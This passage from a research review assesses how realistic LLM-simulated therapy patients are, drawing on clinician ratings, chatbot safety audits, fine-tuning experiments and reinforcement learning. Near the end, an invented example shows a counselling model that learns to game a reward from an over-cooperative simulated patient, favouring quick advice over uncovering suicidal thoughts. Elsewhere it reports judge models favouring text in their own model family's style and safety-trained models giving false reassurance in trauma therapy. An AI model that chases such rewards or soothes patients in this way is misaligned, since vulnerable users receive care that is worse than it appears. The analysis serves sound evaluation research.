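*Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces patients' feelings almost word by word, which gives more detail than counting positive and negative messages. Its RealCBT dataset contains 76 videos of CBT sessions from YouTube and Vimeo, about 16 minutes long on average. The researchers compared the 58 sessions that dealt with anxiety, self-esteem or relationships with dialogues from CACTUS, the large corpus of sessions scripted by GPT-4o. They drew ten separate samples of 58 CACTUS dialogues, each with the same mix of problems as the real sessions. A difference that appears in all ten samples is unlikely to result from the random choice of dialogues.

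Their software looks up each word in a dictionary that scores it from −1 to 1 for pleasantness, excitement and sense of control. It averages the scores over a ten-word window that moves forward one word at a time, producing a curve for each speaker. The researchers then compared the curves' average level and variation, and how fast speakers left and returned to their usual level.

They conclude that real sessions vary more emotionally. The evidence is strong for counsellors, as pleasantness and excitement varied more among the real ones in all ten comparisons. It is weaker for clients. Real clients varied more in excitement in only six of the ten comparisons, and simulated clients tended to vary slightly more in pleasantness. In all ten, however, simulated clients returned to their usual level of pleasantness faster after a change. An over-cooperative patient would show the same pattern,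 becoming upset and then being quickly soothed.

Wang and colleagues also correlated one client's curve with another's. For pleasantness, the average correlation was 0.014 between a real and a simulated client, and 0.015 between two real clients. The researchers regard the first figure as a failure to reproduce the emotional flow of therapy, but even a perfect simulator would score about zero on this test, because people do not share a common emotional course. The correlation of 0.215 between two simulated clients is more informative. It is small, but it suggests that their emotions follow a slightly similar course, perhaps because CACTUS dialogues all come from session plans that lead to a healthier thought.

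The human sample in this comparison, RealCBT, is less authentic than its name implies. "CBT role play" was one of the search terms, so some of the clients were probably acting. Of the 58 clients, 51 were women and 54 had a positive attitude to the session, whereas CACTUS deliberately mixes willing and unwilling clients. The samples matched only on the type of problem, so attitude could explain part of the difference. The method is also limited because a dictionary that scores single words gives "not happy" much the same score as "happy".

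### Real and synthetic trauma therapy

In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the client recounts the traumatic event aloud in the present tense for 30 to 45 minutes, and about every five minutes the therapist asks how distressed the client feels. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compares 200 recorded sessions with real patients, who had consented to the research, to 200 sessions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote.

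Here the real sessions had longer turns, averaging 69 words against 23 in the synthetic ones, counting both speakers. The real turns also varied far more in length, from a word or two to monologues of several hundred words. This reversal makes sense because a client in this therapy has to tell a long story, while the model wrote an exchange of short remarks.

| Comparison | Who the humans were | Words per message or turn, human | Words per message or turn, simulated |
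|---|---|---|---|
| *PSI-Bench* | Actors and crowd workers | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Rudolph and colleagues | Students playing clients | 25 (both speakers) | 29 (both speakers) |
| BN and colleagues | Patients in trauma therapy | 69 (both speakers) | 23 (both speakers) |
| *Screen Before You Serve* | Customers | 19 (median) | 111 (median) |

There is no single human length for simulated patients to match. One tuned to the 18 words of *PSI-Bench* would be a poor imitation of somebody recounting an assault.

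BN and colleagues report that the synthetic sessions matched the real ones in turn-taking, with speaker-switch ratios of 0.98 and 0.99 respectively. But they had first merged consecutive remarks by the same speaker, which makes it almost inevitable that two speakers alternate, so the match is not evidence of realism.

BN and colleagues tested whether real and synthetic sessions differed on each measure of the therapy itself, so a small p-value is evidence of a difference. The p-values were tiny for the coherence of the trauma story, emotional engagement and the handling of avoidance. BN and colleagues call this "strong alignment", but it shows the opposite. They also describe the fall in distress over the session as a weakness of the synthetic data, although the tests found no clear difference there (p-values of 0.07 and 0.10). The highest test statistic is 2,500, the maximum for two groups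 of 50, which suggests that the tests covered 50 sessions on each side, not 200.

Their manual review is more convincing. In one synthetic session, the therapist tells the client "That's a really powerful insight" during the recounting. This sounds kind but breaks the protocol by pulling the client out of the memory. In another, the therapist lets the client avoid the subject. A licensed psychotherapist checked these annotations, though the researchers did not measure agreement between reviewers. A later paper, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026), reports that the real and synthetic sessions had almost the same readability scores, 88.1 and 89.2, but such scores would not detect either of these mistakes.

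### The range of people represented

Even if every simulated patient were believable, a set of them could still leave out many of the people who seek help. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, looked for such gaps by giving four inexpensive models descriptions of 120 groups, defined by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Each model filled in a depression questionnaire 60 times per group, and Keough compared the resulting 28,800 sets of answers with a US national health survey.

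The simulated patients' answers were plausible individually but not as a population. Among those with raised scores, 97% satisfied the diagnostic rule that depression must include low mood or loss of interest. But scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high, on a scale of 0 to 24, in every group that Keough could check, and 18% of the simulated patients reached the threshold for possible treatment, compared with 7.5% of adults. Yet none of the 14,400 questionnaires for cisgender patients reached the severe range, where the survey finds about one adult in 170. The simulated patients also failed to reproduce differences between groups. Black adults score 0.33 points higher than White adults in the survey, but simulated Black patients scored about the same as simulated White patients or slightly lower.

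The prompt partly explains this, because it called for the answers that were statistically likely for the group, and severe depression is not the likely answer for any large group. Models can produce high scores when the prompt names the severity. In *The Average Patient*, models told that they were severely depressed gave a median total of 25 out of 27 on a similar questionnaire. Those told that they were mildly depressed overshot, with a median of 12, which the questionnaire classes as moderate.

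Simulated patients resemble one another in conversation too. *The Average Patient* also put seven models through a scripted interview about the symptoms of depression. When the prompt named only a severity, raters found all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 97% of the interviews. Among real respondents with the same total scores, between 49% and 85% reported all eight. A chatbot that marked every symptom as present, whatever the patient said, would do as well on such patients as one that asked carefully. When the prompt instead gave a real person's symptom profile to put into words, the interviews recovered half to two thirds of the natural variation. The chatbot that marked every symptom then got 81% of symptoms right, and the interviewing system under test got 96–98%.

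Evidence is scarcest on age, culture and language. Keough did not vary age or language. The participants in one human sample in *The Average Patient* were rural Chinese adults aged 60 or over at the start of a depression trial, and the simulated patients varied at most a third as much as they did. But the models were not told to play elderly or Chinese patients, so this result does not show how well they could. They might struggle, because on a questionnaire about physical complaints, 21% of simulated patients reported fainting spells, compared with 76% of real respondents with the same total scores. Depression is easy to overlook in a retired farmer who complains of stomach trouble and dizziness but never mentions sadness, and a model that plays the typical case is unlikely to produce such a patient.

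Many people in treatment have more than one disorder. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation in Digital Psychiatric Intake* (2026) restricts each simulated patient to one main condition to keep the experiment controlled, and leaves combined conditions to future work. Wan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues*, constructed 502 artificial medical records for common combinations of disorders and turned them into 3,000 diagnostic conversations, which psychiatrists validated. The conversations resembled real clinical transcripts in length, word distribution and the way the doctor worked towards a diagnosis. None of those measures shows whether a patient's drinking and panic attacks make each other worse, as a clinician would expect, or appear only as two separate lists of symptoms.

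## How clinicians judge the realism of simulated patients

Word counts can show that simulated patients write more than people do, but a simulated patient can write messages of a realistic length and still behave unlike any patient a clinician has met. Researchers therefore also ask professionals to judge simulated patients, either by rating them from finished conversations or by counselling them and commenting afterwards.

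### Whole conversations about suicide risk

VERA-MH is a safety test in which simulated patients, most of them at some risk of suicide, talk to general chatbots. Clinicians wrote its ten patient profiles, each with a risk level (none, low, high or immediate) and a level of disclosure (low, moderate or high). *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) checks the test against human judgement. Three language models each played all ten patients with each of three chatbots, producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. Six clinicians rated the conversations, three to each. All six were licensed, had 8 to 21 years of experience and worked for Spring Health, which develops the test.

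Clinicians rated the simulated patients on a scale from 1 to 5, giving average scores of 3.43 for how realistic they were as people with mental health concerns and 2.89 for how realistically they communicated. Their main complaint was that the patients repeated themselves. The developers have since given the patients a memory of their earlier statements, which seems to help, but the scores are for the older version.

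Scores differed clearly between models, although all three played the same profiles. For manner of communicating, Google's Gemini 3 scored 3.21, GPT-5 2.90 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 2.52. Each model had only 30 conversations, so the order could change in a larger sample.

The clinicians also estimated each patient's suicide risk from the conversation alone. One of the six had helped write the profiles, so Bentley's analysis excludes that person's answers about the patients. Of the remaining 208 estimates, 149 (71.6%) matched the profile. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinician estimated a lower risk than the profile specified.

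The risk estimates may be low because the models softened the patients' despair, as they tend to do. But a high-risk man who tells people very little should look safer than he is, so some of the low estimates may come from patients who hid their risk convincingly, and the overall percentage doesn't separate these cases from the softened ones.

The disclosure ratings might have distinguished between these explanations, but they matched the profile in only 36.5% of cases (65 of 178), close to the one third expected from guessing among three levels. Of the remaining ratings, 58 were above the intended level and 55 were below it, so the patients were failing to follow the instruction reliably, rather than simply being too open. A chatbot that did well with patients meant to be guarded may therefore have met several who disclosed freely, and the developers could not tell this from the profiles.

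### When raters agree about the chatbot

The same clinicians also scored the chatbots on five aspects of safety, including whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the person to human help. The clinicians agreed well with one another (alpha = 0.77). Agreement between GPT-4o, the judge model, and the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81, and three other judge models scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

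The clinicians and the judge models filled in the same form, which defined each of its 30 items, and this probably explains much of the agreement. Clinicians still disagreed sharply in some cases, because one serious item is enough to put a reply in the worst category. In 63 of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The judge models also missed between 15% and 23% of the worst-category ratings given by a majority of clinicians.

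Bentley acknowledges that colleagues from one company may agree more than outsiders would. The clinicians also trained together and received feedback between batches. All the study's authors work for Spring Health and hold shares in it, so replication by outside clinicians would be valuable.

None of these agreement figures measures how realistic the patients were. Readers can agree that a chatbot failed to ask about suicide even if the simulated patient was unconvincing. The judge model's agreement with the clinicians was similar whether or not the clinicians had found the patient realistic.

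### Single messages from SIM-VAIL

A second group of clinicians judged the simulated users in SIM-VAIL, a chatbot safety audit, much more favourably. Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or mania, and presses the chatbot for something harmful, such as approval of a risky plan. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Nour recruited 27 medical doctors through Prolific, a research recruitment website that checked their licences. The doctors gave 491 ratings on 375 exchanges, each made up of one user message and the chatbot's reply. The users' messages averaged 4.14 out of 5 for realism. Four fifths of the ratings were 4 ("broadly plausible") or 5 ("reads as genuine"), and only 1% were "clearly artificial".

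The two studies differ in at least four ways, and any of them could account for part of the gap:

- **Amount of text.** A doctor who sees one message cannot notice that the patient said the same thing three messages ago, or opened up too soon. Even if four fifths of a patient's messages are convincing and the weak ones fall at random, only about one conversation of ten messages in nine will have no weak message.
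- **Raters.** The six clinicians in the VERA-MH study were psychologists, counsellors and therapists. Of the 11 doctors who gave Nour a specialty, six were family doctors and one was an anaesthetist, and none named psychiatry.
- **Question.** Nour asked whether the doctors could imagine a real person sending the message to a chatbot, and the instructions asked them to set aside the fact that an AI had written it. Many odd messages would pass, because people do send odd messages. "How realistic was the AI user's way of communicating?" is a more demanding question.
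- **Model and prompt.** The gap between Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the VERA-MH study was 0.69 points, more than half the distance between 2.89 and 4.14.

Both averages could be accurate, since a patient can write believable messages that do not add up to a believable conversation. A fairer comparison would ask the same raters the same question about single messages and whole conversations from the same patients, and would mix in messages from real people. Neither study did this, so nobody knows what score these clinicians would give a real person in distress. If real messages averaged 4.2, 4.14 would be excellent, but if they averaged 4.9, many of the simulated ones would be noticeably worse.

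The doctors also rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 10. Two doctors' ratings of the same reply correlated at only 0.41, while a doctor's ratings and the judge model's correlated at 0.49. Nour concludes that the model's ranking is at least as reliable as an independent clinician's, but that is a modest standard when clinicians agree this little. The comparison also favours the model, because inconsistency in both doctors' scores lowers the correlation between them, whereas a consistent model adds little variation of its own. The doctors may have agreed less than Bentley's clinicians because they had a single slider and a list of examples instead of 30 defined items.

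### A patient whose trust has to be earned

*PatientAct* uses ratings to find out which parts of a simulator make a patient realistic. It attributes over-cooperative clients to profiles that list what a client feels without explaining why, and to prompts that make every fact equally easy to reveal.

A PatientAct profile follows the "5 Ps", which clinicians use to explain a case: the presenting problem, what set it off, what made the person vulnerable, what keeps it going and what protects them. It also includes the person's beliefs, coping habits and expectations of other people, including the therapist. A language model splits most of this into separate items and gives each a trust level that the therapist must reach before the client will share it. For example, the client will mention poor sleep at a low level of trust but a painful childhood memory only at a high one.

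Trust is scored from 1 to 4 and starts at 2.5. After each exchange, it rises or falls by 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the therapist's behaviour and the client's attachment style. Anxious clients lose trust quickly if they feel rejected, and avoidant clients gain it slowly. Before the client answers, the software also selects an emotional reaction, such as feeling understood or scared, and a matching behaviour. Resistance can take one of seven forms, including saying very little, changing the subject and becoming defensive.

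Suppose a woman's profile includes a memory of her mother refusing to speak to her for weeks, with a trust threshold of 3.5. In the second message, the therapist asks what home was like when she was little. The memory is relevant, but her trust is only 2.5, so the model cannot use it. The item is also marked as uncomfortable, so she answers, "Fine. Normal. I just need to sleep better, really." If the therapist accepts this and asks about her sleep, her trust may rise by 0.25. After four such gains, the same question could bring out the memory, whereas a therapist who kept pressing would probably never hear it.

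To evaluate PatientAct, its developers wrote 40 clinical situations, half about depression and half about anxiety. GPT-4o played each client four times, once with PatientAct and once with each of three earlier simulators, in 15-turn conversations with the same simulated therapist. Ten people with a background in psychology rated 80 of the 160 conversations without knowing which simulator had produced them, with three raters per conversation. GPT-5.4 rated all 160 using the same guidelines.

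Human raters scored PatientAct highest on all five qualities. It led the next best simulator by 0.67 points on quality of resistance and by 0.63 on behavioural realism, meaning how closely the client resembled a real person in therapy. The table gives three of the five qualities, with the raters' average first and the judge model's second. AnnaAgent adjusts a client's emotions during the conversation, and ConsistentMI tracks a client's readiness to change. The last row is PatientAct without the step that selects a reaction and a behaviour.

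| Simulator | Pace of disclosure (people / judge) | Resistance (people / judge) | Behavioural realism (people / judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientAct | 4.15 / 4.42 | 3.82 / 3.25 | 4.15 / 3.85 |
| PATIENT-Ψ | 3.65 / 4.60 | 3.02 / 2.98 | 3.52 / 3.60 |
| AnnaAgent | 3.50 / 4.05 | 3.08 / 2.92 | 3.37 / 3.23 |
| ConsistentMI | 3.05 / 3.33 | 3.15 / 3.83 | 2.83 / 3.17 |
| PatientAct without the reaction step | 3.75 / 4.75 | 2.98 / 3.45 | 3.55 / 3.92 |

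The judge model ranked the simulators differently than the human raters did. It preferred ConsistentMI's resistance to PatientAct's, and PATIENT-Ψ's pace of disclosure to that of every other complete simulator. It also scored the reduced version of PatientAct above the full one on all five qualities, while the human raters scored the full version higher on each. A developer who relied on the judge would have removed a component that made the patients more believable to people. Correlations between the judge's scores and the human raters' ranged from 0.09 for coherence to 0.37 for emotional authenticity.

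The developers suspect that the judge gives higher scores to text in its own model family's usual style, since OpenAI made both GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o. Judge models also ranked PATIENT-Ψ and a plain GPT-4 patient in the opposite order from practitioners. So the good agreement in the VERA-MH study is little reason to trust a model to score realism. Its judge models checked whether a chatbot had done specific things, such as giving a crisis number, but judging whether a person's reluctance feels authentic requires some idea of how reluctant people behave.

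The human raters also agreed only moderately, with alphas from 0.41 to 0.53, and their backgrounds in psychology may not include experience of treating patients. It is doubtful that a deep profile matters more than the software that controls how it is revealed, as the developers concluded. When they put PatientAct's whole profile into the prompt, so that the model could use any fact at any time, the human ratings fell below PATIENT-Ψ's on all five qualities. The rich profile seems to have helped only when the software controlled access to it. The developers did not test whether more realistic clients make for better training or better tests of chatbots.

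### Counsellors who practised on simulated patients

Someone who counsels a simulated patient can probe it in ways that a reader of transcripts cannot. *Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025) describes SimPatient, an animated character with an alcohol problem that speaks its replies. After each message from the counsellor, a language model updates four numbers: the patient's sense of control, confidence in resisting alcohol, self-awareness and craving. Another model invents an event between sessions, such as a relapse at a party.

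Ten professional and eight student counsellors each held three ten-minute sessions with one simulated patient. On average, they rated the realism of the changes in the patient's state 7.9 out of 10. Students gave higher ratings (8.4) than professionals (7.5), although the groups were too small to show whether experience explains the difference. Many praised the conversation, but several wanted the patient to show more resistance and ambivalence. One professional found the patient too perfect and said that motivational interviewing skills matter most when a client resists. A student noted that real drinkers relapse far more often.

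The participants also had to identify the patient they had met. They recognised the gender in 94% of cases and the occupation in 72%, but did no better than chance on age, ethnicity or personality type. A profile can therefore specify that a patient is 58 without the conversation revealing the patient's age. Steenstra and colleagues state that they measured how faithful the patients seemed to counsellors and did not validate them against real patients.

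The patients in CARE, a training website, had the opposite fault of resisting too much. Experienced counsellors had designed them with Roleplay-doh, the method that turns experts' comments into rules, and the rules included responding to encouragement with hesitation. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried them with 94 novices in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* One participant welcomed the patients' "stubbornness" as an easier introduction to resistant clients. Another found the patient "in a loop" of polite refusals, and said that by the third or fourth suggestion most real people would agree just to end the discussion.

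Such false agreement is also a form of resistance that counsellors need to recognise. Calls for more resistance and complaints about too much of it can therefore have the same cause. SimPatient's clients agreed too easily and CARE's refused whatever the novice suggested, so neither group of trainees could learn much from the patients' responses about which suggestions were good.

### What the novices learned

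Louie and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment, which is stronger evidence of usefulness than comments are. In a 75-minute online session, novices with less than a year of counselling experience each chatted with one simulated patient for 10 minutes, practised with another for 20 and chatted with a third for 10. The researchers randomly chose half of them to receive feedback during the practice from a language model trained on supervisors' comments. The model marked the strengths and weaknesses of each reply, explained them and suggested an alternative. The other half practised without feedback.

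Software then measured how many of each novice's replies showed a skill being used well, comparing the first chat with the last. For suggestions, it counted inappropriate ones:

| Skill | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | down 9.6 points | up 5.4 points (not significant) |
| Strong reflections (restating what the client means) | up 1.4 points (not significant) | up 3.7 points |
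| Strong questions | up 2.4 points (not significant) | up 6.6 points |
| Inappropriate suggestions | down 5.9 points | down 5.5 points (not significant) |

Empathy was the only skill on which the two groups' changes differed significantly. Practising alone seems to have made the novices less empathetic, and Louie and colleagues explain this convincingly. The patients' rules made them resist advice, so both groups gave less of it. But the patients reacted the same way to empathetic and cold replies, so novices without feedback had no reason to keep being empathetic. The last patient was also less emotionally open than the others, which may have led everyone to ask more questions and show less sympathy. That could explain part of the fall in empathy, but not the gap between the groups, since both met the same patients in the same order.

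The novices without feedback did not notice the problem, and their confidence in exploring clients' feelings rose significantly. When asked what they had done well in the last chat, 48% of them mentioned giving suggestions, compared with 14% of those who had received feedback.

These results depend on how the researchers measured skill. The feedback model and the scoring software were trained on the same annotated conversations, so the group with feedback practised towards the standard it was scored on. The software also made errors. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its labels are right with how many real cases it finds, ranged from 0.56 to 0.77 out of 1. The study had no group that trained without AI, no follow-up and no real clients, and its scenarios avoided suicidal thoughts. It therefore shows that feedback improved what novices did with simulated patients, but it doesn't show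 how they would treat real people.

### How much a rating can establish

Clinicians are good at spotting implausible patients, so a low rating from them is a good reason to distrust a simulated patient. A therapist who has treated many depressed people, for example, will notice a client who explains a painful childhood experience in perfect paragraphs. The *PatientAct* raters could also tell versions of a simulator apart without knowing which was which, so their ratings reflect more than politeness towards a new technology. However, a high rating only means that such a person could exist.

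A high realism rating for a simulated patient does not show how common such patients are. Suppose that 90 of 100 simulated patients with suicidal thoughts mention them within three messages. Clinicians might rate every one of these patients as realistic, because some people do speak up that early. But if only 30 in 100 real people did so, the set would test chatbots mainly on the easiest cases. Clinicians who rate one conversation at a time cannot see this mismatch. They would also struggle to estimate the true proportion, because they see people who come for treatment, and many people who confide in a chatbot never seek it.

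High realism ratings also do not guarantee that practising with a simulated patient will improve a counsellor's skills. CARE's novices rated the patients between 6.1 and 6.3 out of 7 for authenticity, yet practising with those patients alone was followed by a drop in empathy. Novices may be lenient judges, but experienced counsellors had also chosen these patients as ready for training. The ratings did not capture a fault in how the patients responded to kindness, which can be seen only by comparing a patient's reactions to different counsellors.

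Medical schools have always relied on expert judgement for the actors who play patients. Barrows built "Patty Dugger" from one real patient and his own knowledge of the disease, and nobody asked whether she was statistically typical. It would be unfair to demand more of a language model that does the same job in a classroom. But the case for actors also rests on reviews, cited by Louie and colleagues, which found that practice with them improves students' skills and confidence. CARE offers some early evidence of this kind for language models. Novices who received feedback made gains in reflections and questions similar in size to those in a study of human supervision during role-play.

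Experts have less to check when an actor plays the patient. A person gets bored, takes offence and misunderstands without being told to, so a teacher mainly has to make sure that the symptoms and history are right. Language models usually get the symptoms and history right but are unreliable at these ordinary reactions, which are harder to check by reading a few transcripts. Teachers also watch actors perform and can correct them, while an automated audit may run thousands of conversations that no clinician reads.

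The comparison with actors is weakest for safety audits. When teachers approve an actor's performance, they judge whether the patient is believable enough for a lesson. That judgement alone cannot show whether a chatbot's replies to the patient predict how it will reply to other people. Simulated patients that clinicians find as believable as actors would be suitable for supervised teaching, but a developer who wants to release a chatbot because it passed an audit with them would still need evidence that the results carry over to real users.

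## What training data does to a counselling model

Researchers can isolate the effect of a set of dialogues by training the same base model several times and changing only the dialogues. The few studies that have done this for counselling suggest that the data changes a model's conversational style more than its knowledge, and that the ranking of the data sets depends heavily on who scores the models.

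### The same model, different dialogues

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *MentalChat16K*, made three versions of each of seven base models, one trained on real interviews, one on synthetic exchanges, and one on both. The interviews came from 378 sessions in which health coaches supported people caring for a palliative or hospice patient. A small language model condensed each page of transcript into one question and one answer, and the researchers kept the 6,338 pairs that were long enough. GPT-3.5 wrote both the questions and the answers in the 9,775 synthetic pairs. Each trained model answered 200 questions from Reddit and another forum, and GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro scored the answers from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, such as empathy and safety.

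Of the two judges, GPT-4 nearly always gave its highest score to the version trained on synthetic data, while Gemini mostly gave its highest to the version trained on interviews. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 gives higher scores to text in the style of GPT-3.5, its predecessor. But four human raters, who ranked the answers to 50 of the questions, were closer to GPT-4. They put the synthetic version first for five of the seven base models and the version trained on both sets first for the other two. The raters were a postdoctoral researcher and three master's students with training in computing and medicine, none of them a counsellor. They judged single answers, where a complete and well-organised reply has an advantage.

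The starting model affected scores more than the training data did. LLaMA-2, a raw text predictor not trained to answer questions, averaged 4.02 across both judges, and all three kinds of training raised it to between 7.66 and 7.87. Mistral-Instruct, already an assistant, started at 7.99. Training on interviews lowered its average to 7.76, and training on synthetic data raised it to 8.04. Much of the improvement in this experiment therefore came from a raw model learning to answer questions, which almost any set of questions and answers could teach.

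In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of one assistant, Llama3-8B-Instruct. They trained one on Psych8k, the pairs that GPT-4 condensed from recorded sessions, and another on CACTUS, the scripts that GPT-4o wrote. For the rest, they had seven language models generate new conversations, playing both therapist and client. They based the clients on the questionnaire scores and backgrounds of 2,090 people in a German study, some with depression and some without.

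The table shows results on practice questions for an American counselling exam and on a test of recognising clients' core beliefs. Each score is the share of each category that a model got right (recall), averaged over categories. The last row is the version trained on conversations generated by Google's Gemma model. Vu and colleagues chose this version for their comparison by therapists.

| Training data for Llama3-8B-Instruct | Exam, direct answer | Exam, reasoning first | Core beliefs |
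|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Psych8k | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| CACTUS | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Questionnaire-based conversations (Gemma) | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The untrained model beat every trained version on the exam. The version trained on CACTUS improved from 0.35 to 0.61 when it reasoned before answering, so training on dialogues probably disrupted how it answers exam questions more than what it knows about counselling.

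Therapists, by contrast, preferred the Gemma version to the untrained model and to the versions trained on CACTUS and Psych8k, although they often rated it equal to the Psych8k version. They compared replies to 120 prompts designed to expose chatbots' weaknesses, without knowing which model had written each reply.

Reply length may explain part of that preference. Messages in CACTUS average 27 tokens, compared with 52 in the Gemma conversations and 55 in Psych8k. The corpora also differ in size, from about 16,000 messages in Psych8k to almost a million in CACTUS. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) has a similar problem because it compares versions of the same Llama model trained on four synthetic corpora, one supplying 28,434 examples and another 8,840. The examples in the largest of its newly trained sets also contain only the client's latest message, while the others include the conversation so far.

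Vu and colleagues also tested whether clinical detail in the patient profile matters. They generated a second set of conversations without the questionnaire scores and trained the same model on it. Its exam results hardly changed. Two therapists, who did not know which conversations had used the questionnaires, rated the simulated therapists higher in the conversations that had, for six of the seven generating models. Their ratings of the simulated clients barely changed. The model playing the therapist had also received the questionnaire results, so it may simply have known more than a real therapist would when meeting a new client.

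These experiments leave out two important comparisons. Neither Xu's nor Vu's team trained the same base model on forum posts rewritten as counselling. Vu's team did include MentaLLaMA, a model trained on social-media text, but it was built on an older Llama model and trained to detect signs of mental illness. The teams also did not train on intact transcripts, because a language model had already condensed both Psych8k and the hospice interviews.

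### Safety before and after training

Xu and colleagues' seven qualities included respect for boundaries, which covers whether an answer points people to professional help when a case is complicated. Four of the base models were already assistants, and three of them received lower boundary scores from GPT-4 after training on interviews. Each cell below gives GPT-4's score first and Gemini's second.

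| Base model | Before training | Interviews | Synthetic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 7.48 / 7.78 | 6.73 / 7.83 | 7.66 / 7.71 | 7.08 / 7.83 |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 7.40 / 6.56 | 6.81 / 7.72 | 7.53 / 7.72 | 7.12 / 7.74 |
| Zephyr | 7.15 / 7.59 | 6.71 / 7.83 | 7.27 / 7.58 | 7.16 / 7.68 |

A fall in safety after interview training would make sense, because a health coach in a session is already the professional help, and a model that imitates coaches could lose the habit of referring people elsewhere. But Gemini scored the same models higher than before training, so it is unclear from the data whether training made them less safe.

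Other evidence suggests that specialised training can weaken safety. BN and colleagues cite JMedEthicBench, a 2026 test of 27 models that used 50,000 conversations designed to provoke unsafe answers. Models trained further on medical material were more vulnerable than others.

BN and colleagues found in their own experiment that the habits of general assistants can also be a clinical problem. Four models responded to 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a therapy in which a patient has to stay with a traumatic memory, and three judge models scored the replies. All four models scored at least 0.91 out of 1 for acknowledging what the patient said, but in the most severe scenarios three scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. They calmed patients who needed to stay with the memory, offered false reassurance, and avoided challenging distorted thoughts that mentioned self-harm.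 BN and colleagues attribute this to safety training, although the four models also differ in other ways.

Training on a counselling corpus could teach a model when to hold back comfort. The same training could also weaken its response to a person in a real crisis, so a developer needs to measure both effects.

Xu's and Vu's tests each ended after one reply, so they could not detect several other failures that develop over a conversation, such as giving advice too early or never finding out that a client is at risk. Vu and colleagues ran no clinical safety tests and state that their models are not ready for public use.

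### Reinforcement learning with a simulated patient

Schmidgall and colleagues scored finished transcripts when they used reinforcement learning. A counselling model can also earn a reward for each reply, and one round of training then usually works like this:

1. The software picks a patient profile and starts a conversation.
2. The counselling model writes a reply. Its choice of words is partly random, so it will try different replies to similar messages over many rounds.
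3. The simulated patient answers, and the simulator updates the patient's state, such as a mood score.
4. A reward rule converts the change into a number.
5. A second model, called the critic, estimates how much reward the counsellor could have expected at that point.
6. The algorithm makes replies that earned more than expected more likely, and the others less likely.

*Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) uses a common algorithm of this type, proximal policy optimization, which limits how far each round can change the model. Let A be the reward earned minus the reward expected, and let r be a reply's new probability divided by its old one. The algorithm maximises the smaller of r × A and c × A, where c is r restricted to a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2. With that range, the model gains nothing by making a successful reply more than 20% more likely in a single round.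 This keeps one lucky conversation from distorting the model, but over thousands of rounds the model will still learn whatever the patient consistently rewards.

Qin and colleagues give the counsellor up to one point when the client's emotion score rises, in proportion to the rise. The counsellor also earns points for moving the session to its next stage, more if the client's emotion score is high, and loses points for departing from the counselling process.

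An invented example shows how an over-cooperative patient can distort training under a simpler version of these rules. The simulated patient is a man who has lost his job and can't get up in the mornings. His profile also includes the belief that his family would manage better without him. His mood starts at 30 out of 100. The counsellor earns a reward of 0.1 for each point his mood rises, up to 1 per reply, and a further 0.5 for each new stage.

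In one conversation, the counsellor tells him to set an alarm for eight and go for a walk before breakfast. He answers, "That's a really good idea. I feel more hopeful already." His mood rises to 42, which earns the maximum of 1 point, and the session moves from exploring the problem to planning, which earns another 0.5. When the counsellor asks which day he will start, he says tomorrow. His mood reaches 48 and the session moves to its closing stage. Together these earn 1.1 more points, for a total of 2.6.

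In another conversation, the counsellor asks what mornings are like. The man says, "I lie there thinking they'd all be better off without me," and his mood drops to 26, so the counsellor earns no points. The counsellor then asks whether he ever thinks about ending his life. He says he sometimes does, and that it's a relief to tell someone. His mood rises to 29, which earns the counsellor 0.3 points. This counsellor has learned the most important fact about the man but earned about a ninth as much as the one who suggested a walk.

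An over-cooperative simulated patient feels better almost as soon as the counsellor offers advice, so training will favour quick solutions. A more realistic patient might answer, "I've tried that," with no change in mood, and the same advice would earn no reward. Qin and colleagues give a larger reward for moving on when the client feels better, which should discourage a counsellor from rushing someone who is upset. This helps much less when the patient feels better so quickly.

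Simulated patients can be easy to please. The smokers that Zhu and colleagues simulated from a full profile mostly agreed to a next step even when the counsellor was confrontational. A reward based only on how a session ends would also miss unrealistic progress along the way. Gong and colleagues compared ten English and Mandarin data sets and found that synthetic dialogues often reach a plausible ending, with distress falling about as far as in real ones, but get there by an emotional path that real conversations do not follow.

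Some developers combine several rewards so that a model cannot score well by exploiting just one of them. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* scores fluency, relevance to the patient's concerns and recognition of emotion, among other things, to prevent replies that follow the scoring rules but are clinically meaningless. This helps when the rewards measure different things, but rewards that all depend on the same simulated patient's reactions will share its faults.

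*PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for the reward models used in counselling, argues that researchers have rarely checked whether such models are valid or reflect the long-term goals of therapy. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) considered using rewards from judge models to train a small model in acceptance and commitment therapy, but gave up after repeated training failures, partly because it could not get a smooth reward signal, in which a slightly better reply earns a slightly higher score.

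### Circular tests

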